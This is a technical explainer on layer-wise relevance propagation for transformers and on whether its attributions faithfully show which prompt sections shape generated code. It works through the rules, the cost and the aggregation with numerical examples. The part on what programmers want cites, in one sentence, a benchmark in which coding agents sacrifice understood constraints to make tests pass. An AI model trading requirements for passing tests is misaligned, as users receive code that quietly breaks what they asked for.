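# Faithfulness of relevance-propagation attributions for code generated by large language models

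## What an attribution for generated code claims

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a neural network's output. It starts from a score the network has computed, such as the score for the next word of a text, and passes that score backward through the layers until every piece of the input has a share of it. Researchers first built LRP for image-processing networks and later adapted it to the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. AttnLRP, a 2024 version, adds rules for the components specific to transformers.

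Language models now write a lot of program code, often from long prompts that combine a task description, requirements, example code and instructions about the form of the answer. When the program is wrong, the programmer wants to know which parts of the prompt shaped it. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to study this in prompts that asked six open models to write optimisation algorithms. They concluded that the example code, together with the short instruction on what to do with it, had the strongest influence. Such a conclusion is reliable only to the extent that the scores match what actually drives the model.

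### One prompt, one program

The following prompt, invented for illustration, has four sections.

```
TASK
Write a Python function unique_words(words) that returns
the list without repeated words.

REQUIREMENT
Treat upper-case and lower-case letters as the same.

EXAMPLE FUNCTION
def count_words(words):
    counts = {}
    for word in words:
        counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1
    return counts

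OUTPUT FORMAT
Return only the code, with no explanation.
```

Suppose that a model answers with this program:

```python
def unique_words(words):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for word in words:
        key = word.lower()
        if key not in seen:
            seen.add(key)
            result.append(word)
    return result
```

A programmer can guess where much of the generated code comes from. The function name appears in the task, the line `for word in words:` appears verbatim in the example function, and `.lower()` does what the requirement asks. But that loop is also the usual way to go through a list in Python, and plenty of public code lower-cases words before comparing them, so the model might have written both lines even if the prompt had contained neither the example nor the requirement. An attribution is supposed to replace these guesses with a measurement.

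### A program as a series of predictions

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces; `unique_words`, for instance, might consist of `unique` and `_words`. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of such pieces, usually tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and a higher logit means a stronger candidate for the next place. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

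$$p_y = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the logit of token $y$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model has written `key = word.` and the only candidates for the next token are `lower`, `casefold` and `strip`, with logits of 14, 12 and 11. Their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent, and adding 5 to all three logits would not change them. LRP usually divides up the logit, so it accounts for the 14 points of `lower` but not directly for its lead over `casefold`.

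*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes each generation step as a classification over the vocabulary, after which the chosen token is added to the input for the next step. A 300-token program therefore takes 300 predictions, and each one after the first depends on those before it. The tool in *TokenScope* (2026) lets a user see this dependence by replacing a token in generated code, such as `return` with `print` in a sorting function, and having the model continue from there on a different branch.

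### What the scores are, and four ways to get them

An attribution is a set of scores that estimate how much each input token contributed to a chosen model output. For a single generation step, Walker and Ewetz define it as a mapping from the model, the generated token $x_t$ and all the tokens before it to a list of scores $(s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$, one for each earlier token. Since the step is a classification, any attribution method for classifiers can be used.

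Programmers usually ask about a line or a whole function rather than a single token. A 100-token prompt and a 300-token program yield 30,000 relevance scores for the prompt alone. Huang and colleagues computed relevance separately for each generated token, starting from its logit, and then combined the results. Combining them requires further choices, such as how to treat relevance assigned to the generated prefix, the code already written.

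Methods for producing the scores fall into four broad families:

- Perturbation methods change or remove parts of the input and record what happens to the output.
- Gradient methods compute how steeply the logit responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each token.
- Attention-based methods take their scores from the weights with which the model's attention layers draw on earlier tokens.
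- Decomposition methods, to which LRP and AttnLRP belong, split the logit itself into contributions that should add up to it.

Perturbation is the easiest method to picture. In *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026), researchers had models translate building regulations into Python scripts, removed each word of a regulation in turn, and recorded the change in the log probability of the script. A positive score meant that the word had made the script more likely, and a negative score meant that it had made the script less likely. Other versions remove words in combination, which soon requires a lot of computation. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues note that an input of 200 tokens has $2^{200}$ possible subsets, and that grouping the tokens into eight meaningful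 units reduces this to 256. A decomposition method needs no altered prompts, which is much of its appeal for long prompts.

The families also measure different things, so one has to know what a score measures before judging whether it is right. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a gradient explains the derivative of the logit, not its value. Decomposition does address the value, but it relies on simplifying assumptions, such as treating certain parts of the network as if they were linear. In the small example, the remaining words of the requirement may be enough to keep the logit of `lower` unchanged if only "lower-case" is deleted. A method that removes one word at a time would then score that word near zero, while a decomposition of the same logit could still give it a large share.

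### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attributions usually appear as heatmaps of the prompt, with darker shades marking higher scores. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision than others. It distinguishes the claim's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

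A heatmap can be plausible but unfaithful to what the output depends on. For example, a heatmap for the token `lower` might put nearly all its colour on the requirement, which most programmers would accept. It would be unfaithful if the model assigned `lower` almost the same probability, even without the requirement, because its training data are full of code that lower-cases words. A faithful heatmap can also look like noise. A heatmap for the token `for` might colour the brackets and indentation of the example function and leave the task description pale, which would be faithful if the logit of `for` depended on the example's layout.

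One could object to the first case that the model may have drawn on the requirement in the original run and merely had a second route to the same token. The objection is a fair one. "What the model used" and "what the output depends on" can come apart, and a loose definition of faithfulness covers both. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, choose dependence and state it in a form that one can check. Let $\Delta\ell_y$ be the change in the logit that an intervention on the input in fact produces, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ the change that the attribution scores predict. The scores agree with the model if

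$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

for every intervention in some agreed set, where $\xi$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. Say that the requirement holds 3 of the 14 points of the logit of `lower`. On the simplest reading of that share, taking the requirement out should bring the logit down to about 11, and if it only falls to 13.9 the scores have failed.

Madsen and colleagues add a second condition, that the altered input must resemble the model's training data. Otherwise, a change in the output may reflect the unusual prompt and have little to do with the role of the missing text. They use the two conditions to argue for their own model, which they trained on masked inputs so that a mask properly represents a missing token. The conditions are useful even if one rejects that argument. Deletion tests remove the high-scoring text and measure the change in the output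 score, but there is no guarantee that ordinary code models were trained on inputs with such gaps.

Asking programmers whether a heatmap looks right does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the heatmaps show how the model reached its answer.

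For code, intuition may be an especially poor guide. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of earlier tokens that were enough to preserve a model's prediction. For a Python model with 110 million parameters, the sets consisted far more of indentation and punctuation than of conditional logic. In a study with 37 participants, the overlap with developers' own explanations was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for a second model that wrote tests, where 1 means identical sets. These explanations are plainly implausible, but the overlap cannot show whether they are also unfaithful, because a very small model may well base its predictions on indentation.

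Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any heatmap is much simpler than the computation it describes, so someone will always find inputs for which it misrepresents the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for degrees of faithfulness and a way to decide when a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. The field has not agreed on how to decide this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and each substitute test relies on its own assumptions.

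### What programmers want from the scores

How faithful an attribution needs to be depends on what the programmer plans to do with it. Programmers often want to find requirements that the model has ignored. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports such failures, including web components with inline style objects, a familiar default, where the prompt had explicitly demanded CSS Modules. A low score on a requirement might serve as a warning, but Vitale and colleagues read such a score in two ways. Either the model passed over the requirement and the code may be faulty, or the code is correct anyway and the requirement was never needed. In the running example, a near-zero score for the requirement could go with a program that lacks `.lower()` or with the program shown above, and the programmer has to look at the code to tell which.

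That reasoning works only if the low score is faithful. With an unfaithful method, there is a third possibility, that the requirement mattered and the method failed to detect it. A falsely high score is worse, because a programmer who sees the requirement shaded dark may skip the check. Even a faithful high score does not prove that the model complied. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, distinguishes constraints that the agent never registered from those it misunderstood and those it understood but sacrificed to another goal, such as making the tests pass. In the last two cases, the text of the constraint may have strongly influenced the code.

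Attributions can also be used to shorten prompts. Long prompts cost money, and text that contributes nothing looks safe to cut. ProCut, described in *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), scores the meaningful units of a prompt template and prunes those of low utility. Results from pruning are mixed. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), cutting passages with low attribution improved a model's answers to questions that draw on several documents. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), gradient and attention scores helped little in pruning classification prompts for GPT-2, a small early language model. Neither experiment involved LRP or generated code, so they mainly show that success varies with the method and the setting. For pruning, text with a low score must be safe to remove, even when several pieces are removed at once. A programmer may be able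 to delete either "upper-case" or "lower-case" from the requirement, but deleting both loses the point of the sentence.

The third use is deciding which section to edit, and Huang and colleagues used their scores this way. Having found that example code weighed heavily, they built a search procedure that gives the model established optimisation algorithms as examples, where earlier systems had mostly varied the wording of the instructions. It achieved the best average rank in five of six settings against six competing methods. This result supports the procedure but is weak evidence for the attributions, since strong example code might well help a model whatever the scores had been. To guide an edit, the scores must predict the effect of replacing a section with different text, which goes beyond predicting the effect of removing it. If the example function scores highest for `unique_words`,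 a programmer will rewrite the example. But if the loop actually comes from the model's tendencies, the new example will change very little, and the sentence in the requirement that needed work will remain unedited.

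## How relevance is passed back through a transformer

To explain why a model wrote `lower` after `key = word.`, LRP divides the token's logit of 14 among the numbers that the network computed to produce it. Each step of the division follows a fixed rule for that kind of operation. The versions of LRP for transformers use largely the same rules for simple operations and differ mainly in how they handle attention.

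### Sharing out one score

A neural network consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers in the layer below. LRP gives every neuron a relevance. Let $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ be the part of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to its input $i$. An input that feeds several neurons collects a part from each of them, so $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. If each neuron hands down exactly as much relevance as it received, the total stays the same from layer $l$ to the layer below:

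$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_{i,j} R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)}$$

This property is called conservation. As Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP*, it gives the scores a scale, so a relevance of 3 means 3 of the logit's 14 points. But conservation does not determine how the points are divided among the words of the prompt, since a method that gave all 14 points to the first word of every prompt would also conserve relevance.

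For a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, most versions share relevance by the epsilon rule. If the layer computes $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to the term it added to the sum. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias $b_j$ has an output of $2 \times 3 + 1 \times (-2) = 4$. If this output is the score to be explained, the neuron's relevance is 4, and its inputs receive $\tfrac{6}{4} \times 4 = 6$ and $\tfrac{-2}{4} \times 4 = -2$. The second input has negative relevance because it lowered the output. The first receives more than the whole score, but the two values still sum to 4. Deeper in the network, the relevance that reaches a neuron usually differs from the neuron's output. If this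 neuron received a relevance of only 2, its inputs would receive 3 and −1.

A bias also receives relevance. With a bias of 1, the output would be 5, the inputs would still receive 6 and −2, and the bias would absorb the remaining 1. Achtibat and colleagues regard this relevance as preserved, since a bias can be treated as an extra neuron whose output is always 1. However, the scores of the input tokens alone don't add up to the full logit.

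The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the second weight were −5.99, the terms 6 and −5.99 would almost cancel, leaving an output of 0.01. One point of relevance arriving at this neuron would then split into 600 and −599. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 would halve both numbers, but half of the incoming point would disappear. In practice $\epsilon$ is far smaller than typical outputs and absorbs almost no relevance.

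### The operations between prompt and logit

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the list has 2,048 entries. Each layer updates these lists through an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The model adds each block's output to the list that went into it. Addition is a linear operation with weights of 1, so the epsilon rule can handle it. After the last layer, the model computes the logit for `lower` by multiplying the final token's list by a stored list of weights for `lower`.

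Inside an attention block, linear layers compute a query, a key and a value for every token. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the resulting scores into attention weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key. When the model is about to write `lower`, the query at the end of the prefix may match the key of "lower-case" in the requirement, and the corresponding value then adds information about lower-casing at that position. A full explanation would cover both why the model attended to that word and what information the word contributed. The epsilon rule alone cannot explain either, because the softmax is not linear and $AV$ multiplies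 two quantities that both depend on the prompt.

AttnLRP obtains its rules for such operations from a Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function by a straight-line approximation around some reference point:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\, x_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

The slope $J_{ji}$ measures how fast output $j$ changes with input $i$ at the reference point, and $\tilde{b}_j$ is the part of the output that the slopes don't explain. The function then has the form of a linear layer with a bias, so input $i$ receives the fraction $J_{ji} x_i / f_j(x)$ of output $j$'s relevance. Achtibat and colleagues decide separately for each operation where to put the reference point and what to do with the share of $\tilde{b}_j$.

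### Attention products

One entry of the attention output is a sum of products, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$. AttnLRP first shares the relevance of this entry among the products with the epsilon rule and then gives each factor half of its product's share. For an attention weight, the two steps combine to

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}\, R_{jp}$$

and the formula for a value is the same except that it sums over $j$. Say that the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the values are 4 and 8. The products are 3 and 2, and the output is 5. If 5 points of relevance arrive, the first weight and the first value receive 1.5 each, and the second weight and the second value receive 1 each.

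The argument for the equal split is that the product is zero if either factor is zero, so there is also no constant part that would justify a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues also derive the split from Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each player adds over all orders in which the players could join. In the product $0.75 \times 4$, the factor that joins first adds nothing and the one that joins second adds 3, so each averages 1.5. The result depends on how one writes the formula, since $y$ would receive a third of the relevance of $x \cdot x \cdot y$ but half of that of $x^2 \cdot y$.

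### The softmax

The relevance that reaches the attention weights has to pass through the softmax to get to the queries and keys. AttnLRP expands the softmax around the actual input and lets the bias term keep its share. With $x_i$ for a score before the softmax, $s_i$ for the resulting weight and $R_j^{(l)}$ for the relevance of each weight, the rule is

$$R_i^{(l-1)} = x_i \Big( R_i^{(l)} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{(l)} \Big)$$

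For example, the softmax turns scores of 2 and 1 into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives $2 \times (1 - 0.73) = 0.54$. The second receives $1 \times (0 - 0.27) = -0.27$, which is negative because a higher second score would have reduced the first weight. The two add up to 0.27, and the bias term absorbs the remaining 0.73.

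Achtibat and colleagues defend losing this much relevance in one step by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ inputs returns $1/N$ for each of them even when all the inputs are zero, so the inputs cannot account for the whole output. This is a reason to include a bias term, but it does not make the individual shares unique. Adding 5 to both scores would leave the weights unchanged, yet the rule would now assign the scores about 1.88 and −1.61, which still sum to 0.27.

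When one weight is close to 1, the slopes of the softmax are close to zero and the bias term absorbs almost all the relevance. This does limited damage inside attention, because half of each product's relevance passes through the values and bypasses the softmax. The model's output has no such second route, so if LRP started from the probability, it would pass back almost no relevance for a closing bracket predicted with 99.9 percent probability. This is one practical reason to start from the logit. For users who want to explain the probability, Achtibat and colleagues suggest first flattening the distribution by dividing the logits by a number larger than 1, but they have not tested this.

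### Normalisation, activations and experts

Transformers repeatedly rescale each token's numbers to keep them in a manageable range. The main step is the division $f_j(x) = x_j / g(x)$, where $g(x)$ measures the typical size of the inputs: the standard deviation in LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean, or the root mean square in RMSNorm. A Taylor expansion around the actual input fails here because it attributes almost nothing to the inputs. If they all grow by one percent, $g(x)$ does too, and the output barely changes. For LayerNorm, the expansion's bias term would absorb a fraction $\mathrm{Var}[x] / (\mathrm{Var}[x] + \varepsilon)$ of the relevance, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant in the layer itself. With a variance of 1 and the usual $\varepsilon$ of one millionth, that is more than 99.99 percent.

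AttnLRP therefore passes relevance through the division unchanged, $R_i^{(l-1)} = R_i^{(l)}$, which amounts to treating $g(x)$ as a constant. Ali and colleagues had already introduced this as a heuristic in 2022. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero, and they use the epsilon rule for the linear parts of the layer, such as subtracting the mean. The same framework gives the useless result above when applied at a different reference point, so the derivation does not justify the rule by itself, and part of the case for the rule is that it works better.

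An activation function acts on each number separately, so all of an output's relevance goes to its one input. Many recent models, including Llama 2, also have a gate in the feed-forward block, $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 x) \odot W_2 x$, which multiplies an activated list by a second list, entry by entry. AttnLRP treats the gate as another product and gives each factor half of the relevance.

Mixture-of-experts models contain several feed-forward networks, the experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

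$$y = \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_g x)\big)_i \; \mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

The router computes a score for each expert with the weights $W_g$, TopK keeps the highest scores, and the softmax turns these into the weights of the sum. The existing rules for products and softmax cover this layer. Half the relevance of each product goes into the expert, and half goes to its routing weight and from there through the softmax to the router. The router receives relevance because the token's content determines which experts run. In Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, the token with the highest relevance lay in the answer for 96 percent of questions when relevance was sent through the router, compared with 78 percent when it was not. An expert that narrowly missed selection still receives no relevance, because it took no part in the computation.

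### Earlier ways of handling attention

Before AttnLRP, several groups applied LRP to transformers by reusing rules from other networks. Achtibat et al. discuss versions by Ding et al. (2017), Voita et al. (2021) and Chefer et al. (2021), as well as CP-LRP (Ali et al., 2022).

| Version | Softmax | Product of attention weights and values |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Passes relevance straight through | Epsilon rule applied to both factors, with $\epsilon = 0$ |
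| Voita and colleagues | Taylor expansion, with the bias share spread evenly over the inputs | Rule for positive contributions only, applied to both factors |
| Chefer and colleagues | Passes relevance straight through | Epsilon rule applied to both factors, with $\epsilon = 0$, then rescaling |
| CP-LRP | Treats the attention weights as constants | Epsilon rule applied to the values only |

Achtibat and colleagues inferred the softmax entry for Ding and colleagues' version, because the original paper does not discuss the softmax.

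Applying the epsilon rule to both the attention weights and the values counts the relevance twice, because the rule scores each factor as if the other were fixed. In the example with an output of 5, each factor would receive the full 5 points, for a total of 10, and the error would recur in every attention layer. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance afterwards to restore the total. Achtibat and colleagues accept that rescaling conserves relevance but object that it does not follow from the Taylor framework.

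Achtibat and colleagues object to the strictly conserving softmax rules because they are numerically unstable. If a score before the softmax is exactly zero, its attention weight is still positive and may carry relevance, which a strictly conserving rule can assign to the zero score. One layer further down, the epsilon rule divides by that zero plus $\epsilon$, and the result explodes. Leaving out the bias term avoids this but can flip the signs of the scores. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate the explosion with Llama 2-7B, which was given a passage about Mount Everest and was completing a sentence about the height that an expedition reached in 1922. The relevances lay between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP and CP-LRP, but reached about $\pm 10^{15}$ under either of the strictly conserving softmax rules, whose heatmaps looked like random noise.

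CP-LRP avoids both problems by sending no relevance through the softmax. It treats the attention weights as constants, so the attention output is a linear function of the values and the epsilon rule conserves relevance. In the numerical example, the values 4 and 8 receive 3 and 2 points, and the attention weights receive none. Arras and colleagues trace this choice to earlier work on recurrent networks, where a rule gave all the relevance of a product to the "signal" and none to the "gate" that regulated it.

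According to Achtibat and colleagues, CP-LRP's attributions are less faithful because queries and keys receive no relevance. The method can assign relevance to "lower-case" for the information the model took from it, but it cannot assign relevance to the text that made the model attend there for having done so. This could matter a great deal for code. Suppose a prompt defines five helper functions and the generated prefix contains the name of one. If the name serves mainly to direct attention to the right definition, CP-LRP will assign relevance to the definition and may assign very little to the name.

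The Everest example is weaker evidence against CP-LRP than against the unstable versions. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP highlighted the correct figure most strongly, whereas CP-LRP put much of its relevance on the marker that opens the text and on words such as "Context" and "attracts", which they call irrelevant. These words are irrelevant to a reader, but the example does not show that the model ignored them. Blocking the softmax also removes one source of noise. Achtibat and colleagues recommend it for image models where speed matters, because the difference in faithfulness was minimal for those models.

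### Relevance as input times a modified gradient

Explicit LRP software replaces the backward step of every layer with a relevance rule. The epsilon rule is closely related to the gradient, which deep-learning software computes automatically, so using the gradient is quicker. In the worked case with inputs 2 and 1, the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs is the two weights, 3 and −2. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 6 and −2, the same relevances as before.

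Arras and colleagues prove that this holds for entire networks. Let $d_j$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to neuron $j$, and assume that $R_j = d_j z_j$. By the chain rule, the gradient at an input of a linear layer is $d_i = \sum_j w_{ji} d_j$. Multiplying by $x_i$ and replacing $d_j$ with $R_j / z_j$ gives

$$R_i = x_i d_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, R_j$$

which is the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$. The software never carries out the division, so it needs no stabiliser.

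The other operations require small changes that leave the model's output as it was but alter its gradient. The programmer marks part of a formula as a constant, and the software then ignores that part when it computes slopes:

- For a product, half of $a \cdot b$ stays as it is and the other half becomes a constant. The gradient halves, and so does the relevance of each factor.
- For an activation function $g$, the layer computes $x$ times the ratio $g(x)/x$, with the ratio held constant, so that relevance passes through unchanged.
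- For a normalisation layer, the divisor $g(x)$ becomes a constant.
- The softmax needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for it is already identical to input times gradient.

CP-LRP fits the same scheme, with the attention weights held constant instead of half of each product. The procedure for one generated token is then short, here in simplified Python:

```python
use_modified_layers(model)
x = embed(prompt + generated_prefix)    # one list of numbers per token
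x.requires_grad_()
logit = model(x)[-1, chosen_token]      # score of the token to explain
logit.backward()                        # one backward pass
scores = (x * x.grad).sum(dim=-1)       # one signed score per token
```

The last line turns thousands of relevances into a single score for each token by summing over the entries of its embedding:

$$R_t = \sum_d x_{t,d}\, \tilde{g}_{t,d}$$

where $\tilde{g}$ is the modified gradient. Positive and negative entries can cancel in this sum. A token whose entries add up to +5 and −4.9 ends with a score of 0.1, just like a token that hardly figured in the computation. The sum also covers only the token's embedding, so relevance that belongs to its position in the text can be lost. The tokens of the generated prefix receive scores in the same way as those of the prompt.

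Because the method computes relevance at every layer, one can also follow how it spreads across the tokens. *Latent Feature Attribution*, a documentation page for LXT, the software library that accompanies AttnLRP, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. The model predicts "dogs" after a sentence about someone's cats and dogs that ends in "My cats love to play with my". In the later layers, nearly all the relevance is on the final "my", where the model makes its prediction. In earlier layers, it reaches the previous mentions of "cats" and "dogs" and the marker that opens the text, which has negative relevance. The page suggests that the model may use the marker as a scratch pad, but the trace alone cannot confirm this.

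The code on that page starts the backward pass with the value of the logit, whereas the derivation above starts it with 1. In the worked case, this would give 24 and −8 instead of 6 and −2. The code then divides each layer's scores by the largest magnitude, so the page's pictures are unaffected. If raw scores were compared without such a step, output tokens with large logits would carry extra weight, and the scores would no longer be shares of the logit.

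Arras and colleagues compared the gradient version of AttnLRP with an LXT implementation that computed each relevance explicitly. The gradient version was 1.8 to 2 times as fast on a small BERT model and about 1.5 to 1.6 times on Llama-3.2-1B. LXT's documentation now also uses input times gradient.

### What it costs to explain a program

LRP takes little compute to explain a single output token. Achtibat and colleagues report that it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the prompt is, when the software uses checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. A method that perturbs one token at a time needs a forward pass for every input token, so a 400-token input requires 400 passes.

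For a whole program, however, LRP needs one backward pass per logit, so a 300-token program takes 300 passes. Leave-one-out removes one prompt token at a time, and a single forward pass over the altered prompt and the original program gives the scores of all 300 program tokens. A 100-token prompt therefore needs about 100 forward passes for the full set of 30,000 scores. Removing four whole prompt sections in turn needs only four, plus one for the original prompt. LRP needs fewer passes than leave-one-out only when the prompt has more tokens than the part of the output one wants to explain.

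Once the forward pass is complete, the backward rules add up contributions, so a single backward pass started from several output tokens gives the sum of their heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues describe this for answers of more than one token. But the sum doesn't show which part of the prompt influenced which line of code, and the output tokens can't be weighted according to their separate heatmaps. Huang and colleagues needed separate heatmaps for each of many programs. Their models wrote a new algorithm at every step of an evolutionary search, and whenever one beat the best so far, its code went into the next prompt. The analysis averaged over the resulting pairs of prompts and programs from five optimisation problems and six models.

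Memory can be a harder limit than time. A backward pass needs intermediate results that a forward pass can discard. AttnLRP also needs the attention weights, so Achtibat and colleagues could not use FlashAttention, a common memory-saving implementation of attention. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, AttnLRP ran out of memory on Llama 2-70B with its full context of 4,096 tokens, even with checkpointing, while a perturbation method could still run.

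Storing numbers with fewer bits would help, but its effect on the scores is only partly known. Arras and colleagues found that half precision made almost no difference to their evaluation. Achtibat and colleagues ran Mixtral with weights compressed to four bits and left the effect of compression on the attributions to future work.

### Applying the rules without code for each architecture

Each family of models needs its own version of the modified layers. The LXT library, for example, supports a fixed list that includes Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and a new architecture needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes DynamicLRP to avoid this. The method attaches relevance rules to elementary operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. There are far fewer kinds of operations than kinds of layers, and the paper provides rules for 47 of them.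 The method then follows the computation graph, the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps to compute gradients.

This record contains only what gradients require. For $c = a + b$, both slopes are 1, so the software stores neither $a$ nor $b$, but relevance cannot be divided between them without their values. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a stored value from which it can recompute the missing ones. It then fills in the postponed relevance for the operations it has passed. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the running time stays within the same order as that of an ordinary backward pass.

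One propagation rule shares relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If the terms are 6 and −2 and the relevance is 4, this rule assigns them 3 and 1, while the epsilon rule assigns 6 and −2. Both rules conserve the total, but the absolute-size rule hides that the second term lowered the output. Software that applies "LRP" to any model can therefore produce different heatmaps depending on which rules it uses.

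Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 architectures for language, images and audio and found that DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in their graphs (99.92 percent), including every operation in small versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. DynamicLRP can therefore run on those models, but its faithfulness was tested on others. In question answering, the highest-scoring token lay within the correct answer in 93.70 percent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.06 percent for Flan-T5-large, and only the Flan-T5 test used AttnLRP's rules. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a deletion test. DynamicLRP was faster (9.7 images per second against 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 gigabytes against 0.96). On VGG16, an older image network, it scored 1.77 against 1.69 for an established LRP library. None of these tests involved a model writing code, so they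 don't show whether DynamicLRP's scores are right for that use.

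## From token scores to scores for prompt sections

Running LRP once for every token of a program produces a table of signed scores, with one row per prompt token and one column per generated token. A programmer who wants to know whether the model used the requirement needs to aggregate the scores for that section into a single number. *Inseq* (2023), which describes a toolkit for attributing generated text, calls aggregation "a fundamental but often overlooked step". Different ways of aggregating can rank different sections highest, even if every score in the table is correct.

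### The formula of Huang and colleagues

Let $R_{i,j}$ be the relevance of prompt token $i$ for generated token $j$. Let $P$ be the set of prompt tokens, $T$ the set of code tokens in the output and $C$ one section of the prompt. Huang and colleagues compute

$$\hat R_{i,j} = \frac{|R_{i,j}|}{\sum_{k \in P} |R_{k,j}|}, \qquad R_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \hat R_{i,j}, \qquad R_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} R_i$$

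Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of each score and divide it by the sum of the absolute scores of all prompt tokens for that output token. They average these fractions over the code tokens to get one score per prompt token, then average those scores over the tokens of the section. The set $P$ contains only tokens from the text of the prompt. It excludes the generated prefix, special tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker, and the chat template, which is the fixed text that separates the user's message from the model's answer.

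The first version of the paper summed over the output tokens and, for its heatmaps, divided by the largest result:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j \hat R_{i,j}}{\max_k \sum_j \hat R_{k,j}}$$

For a single prompt and program, this differs from the current $R_i$ only by a constant factor, so the prompt tokens keep their order. Comparisons between programs can change, because the darkest token in the older heatmaps always scores 1, whether it held 30 percent of the prompt's relevance or 2 percent. The older formula for a section also used the output-token index for the section's tokens, so readers had to guess how the output tokens entered the average.

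Taking the magnitudes of token scores at this stage cannot recover the positive and negative relevance that already cancelled in the sum over each token's embedding. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which applies LRP to model failures on benchmarks, computes its token scores with the same kind of sum.

### A worked example

Say that a model writes the two-token program `main()`, which consists of `main` and `()`. Section A of the prompt has one token and section B has three. LRP returns these scores, invented for illustration:

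| Input token | Relevance for `main` | Relevance for `()` |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 |
| B, token 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B, token 2 | −3 | −0.3 |
| B, token 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Generated prefix (`main`) | none yet | 9 |

For `main`, the prompt's magnitudes add up to 10, so A receives 0.3 and the tokens of B receive 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. For `()`, the magnitudes add up to 1, so A receives 0.1 and each token of B receives 0.3. Averaged over the two output tokens, A has 0.2 and the tokens of B have 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives B a mean of about 0.27. By the formula of Huang and colleagues, B therefore shaped the program more than A did.

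Other choices give other winners. The rows without normalisation add the scores of the two output tokens.

| Way of combining the scores | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitudes, per-output normalisation, section mean | 0.20 | 0.27 | B |
| The same, with the generated prefix in the denominator | 0.155 | 0.132 | A |
| Magnitudes, no normalisation, section mean | 3.1 | 2.63 | A |
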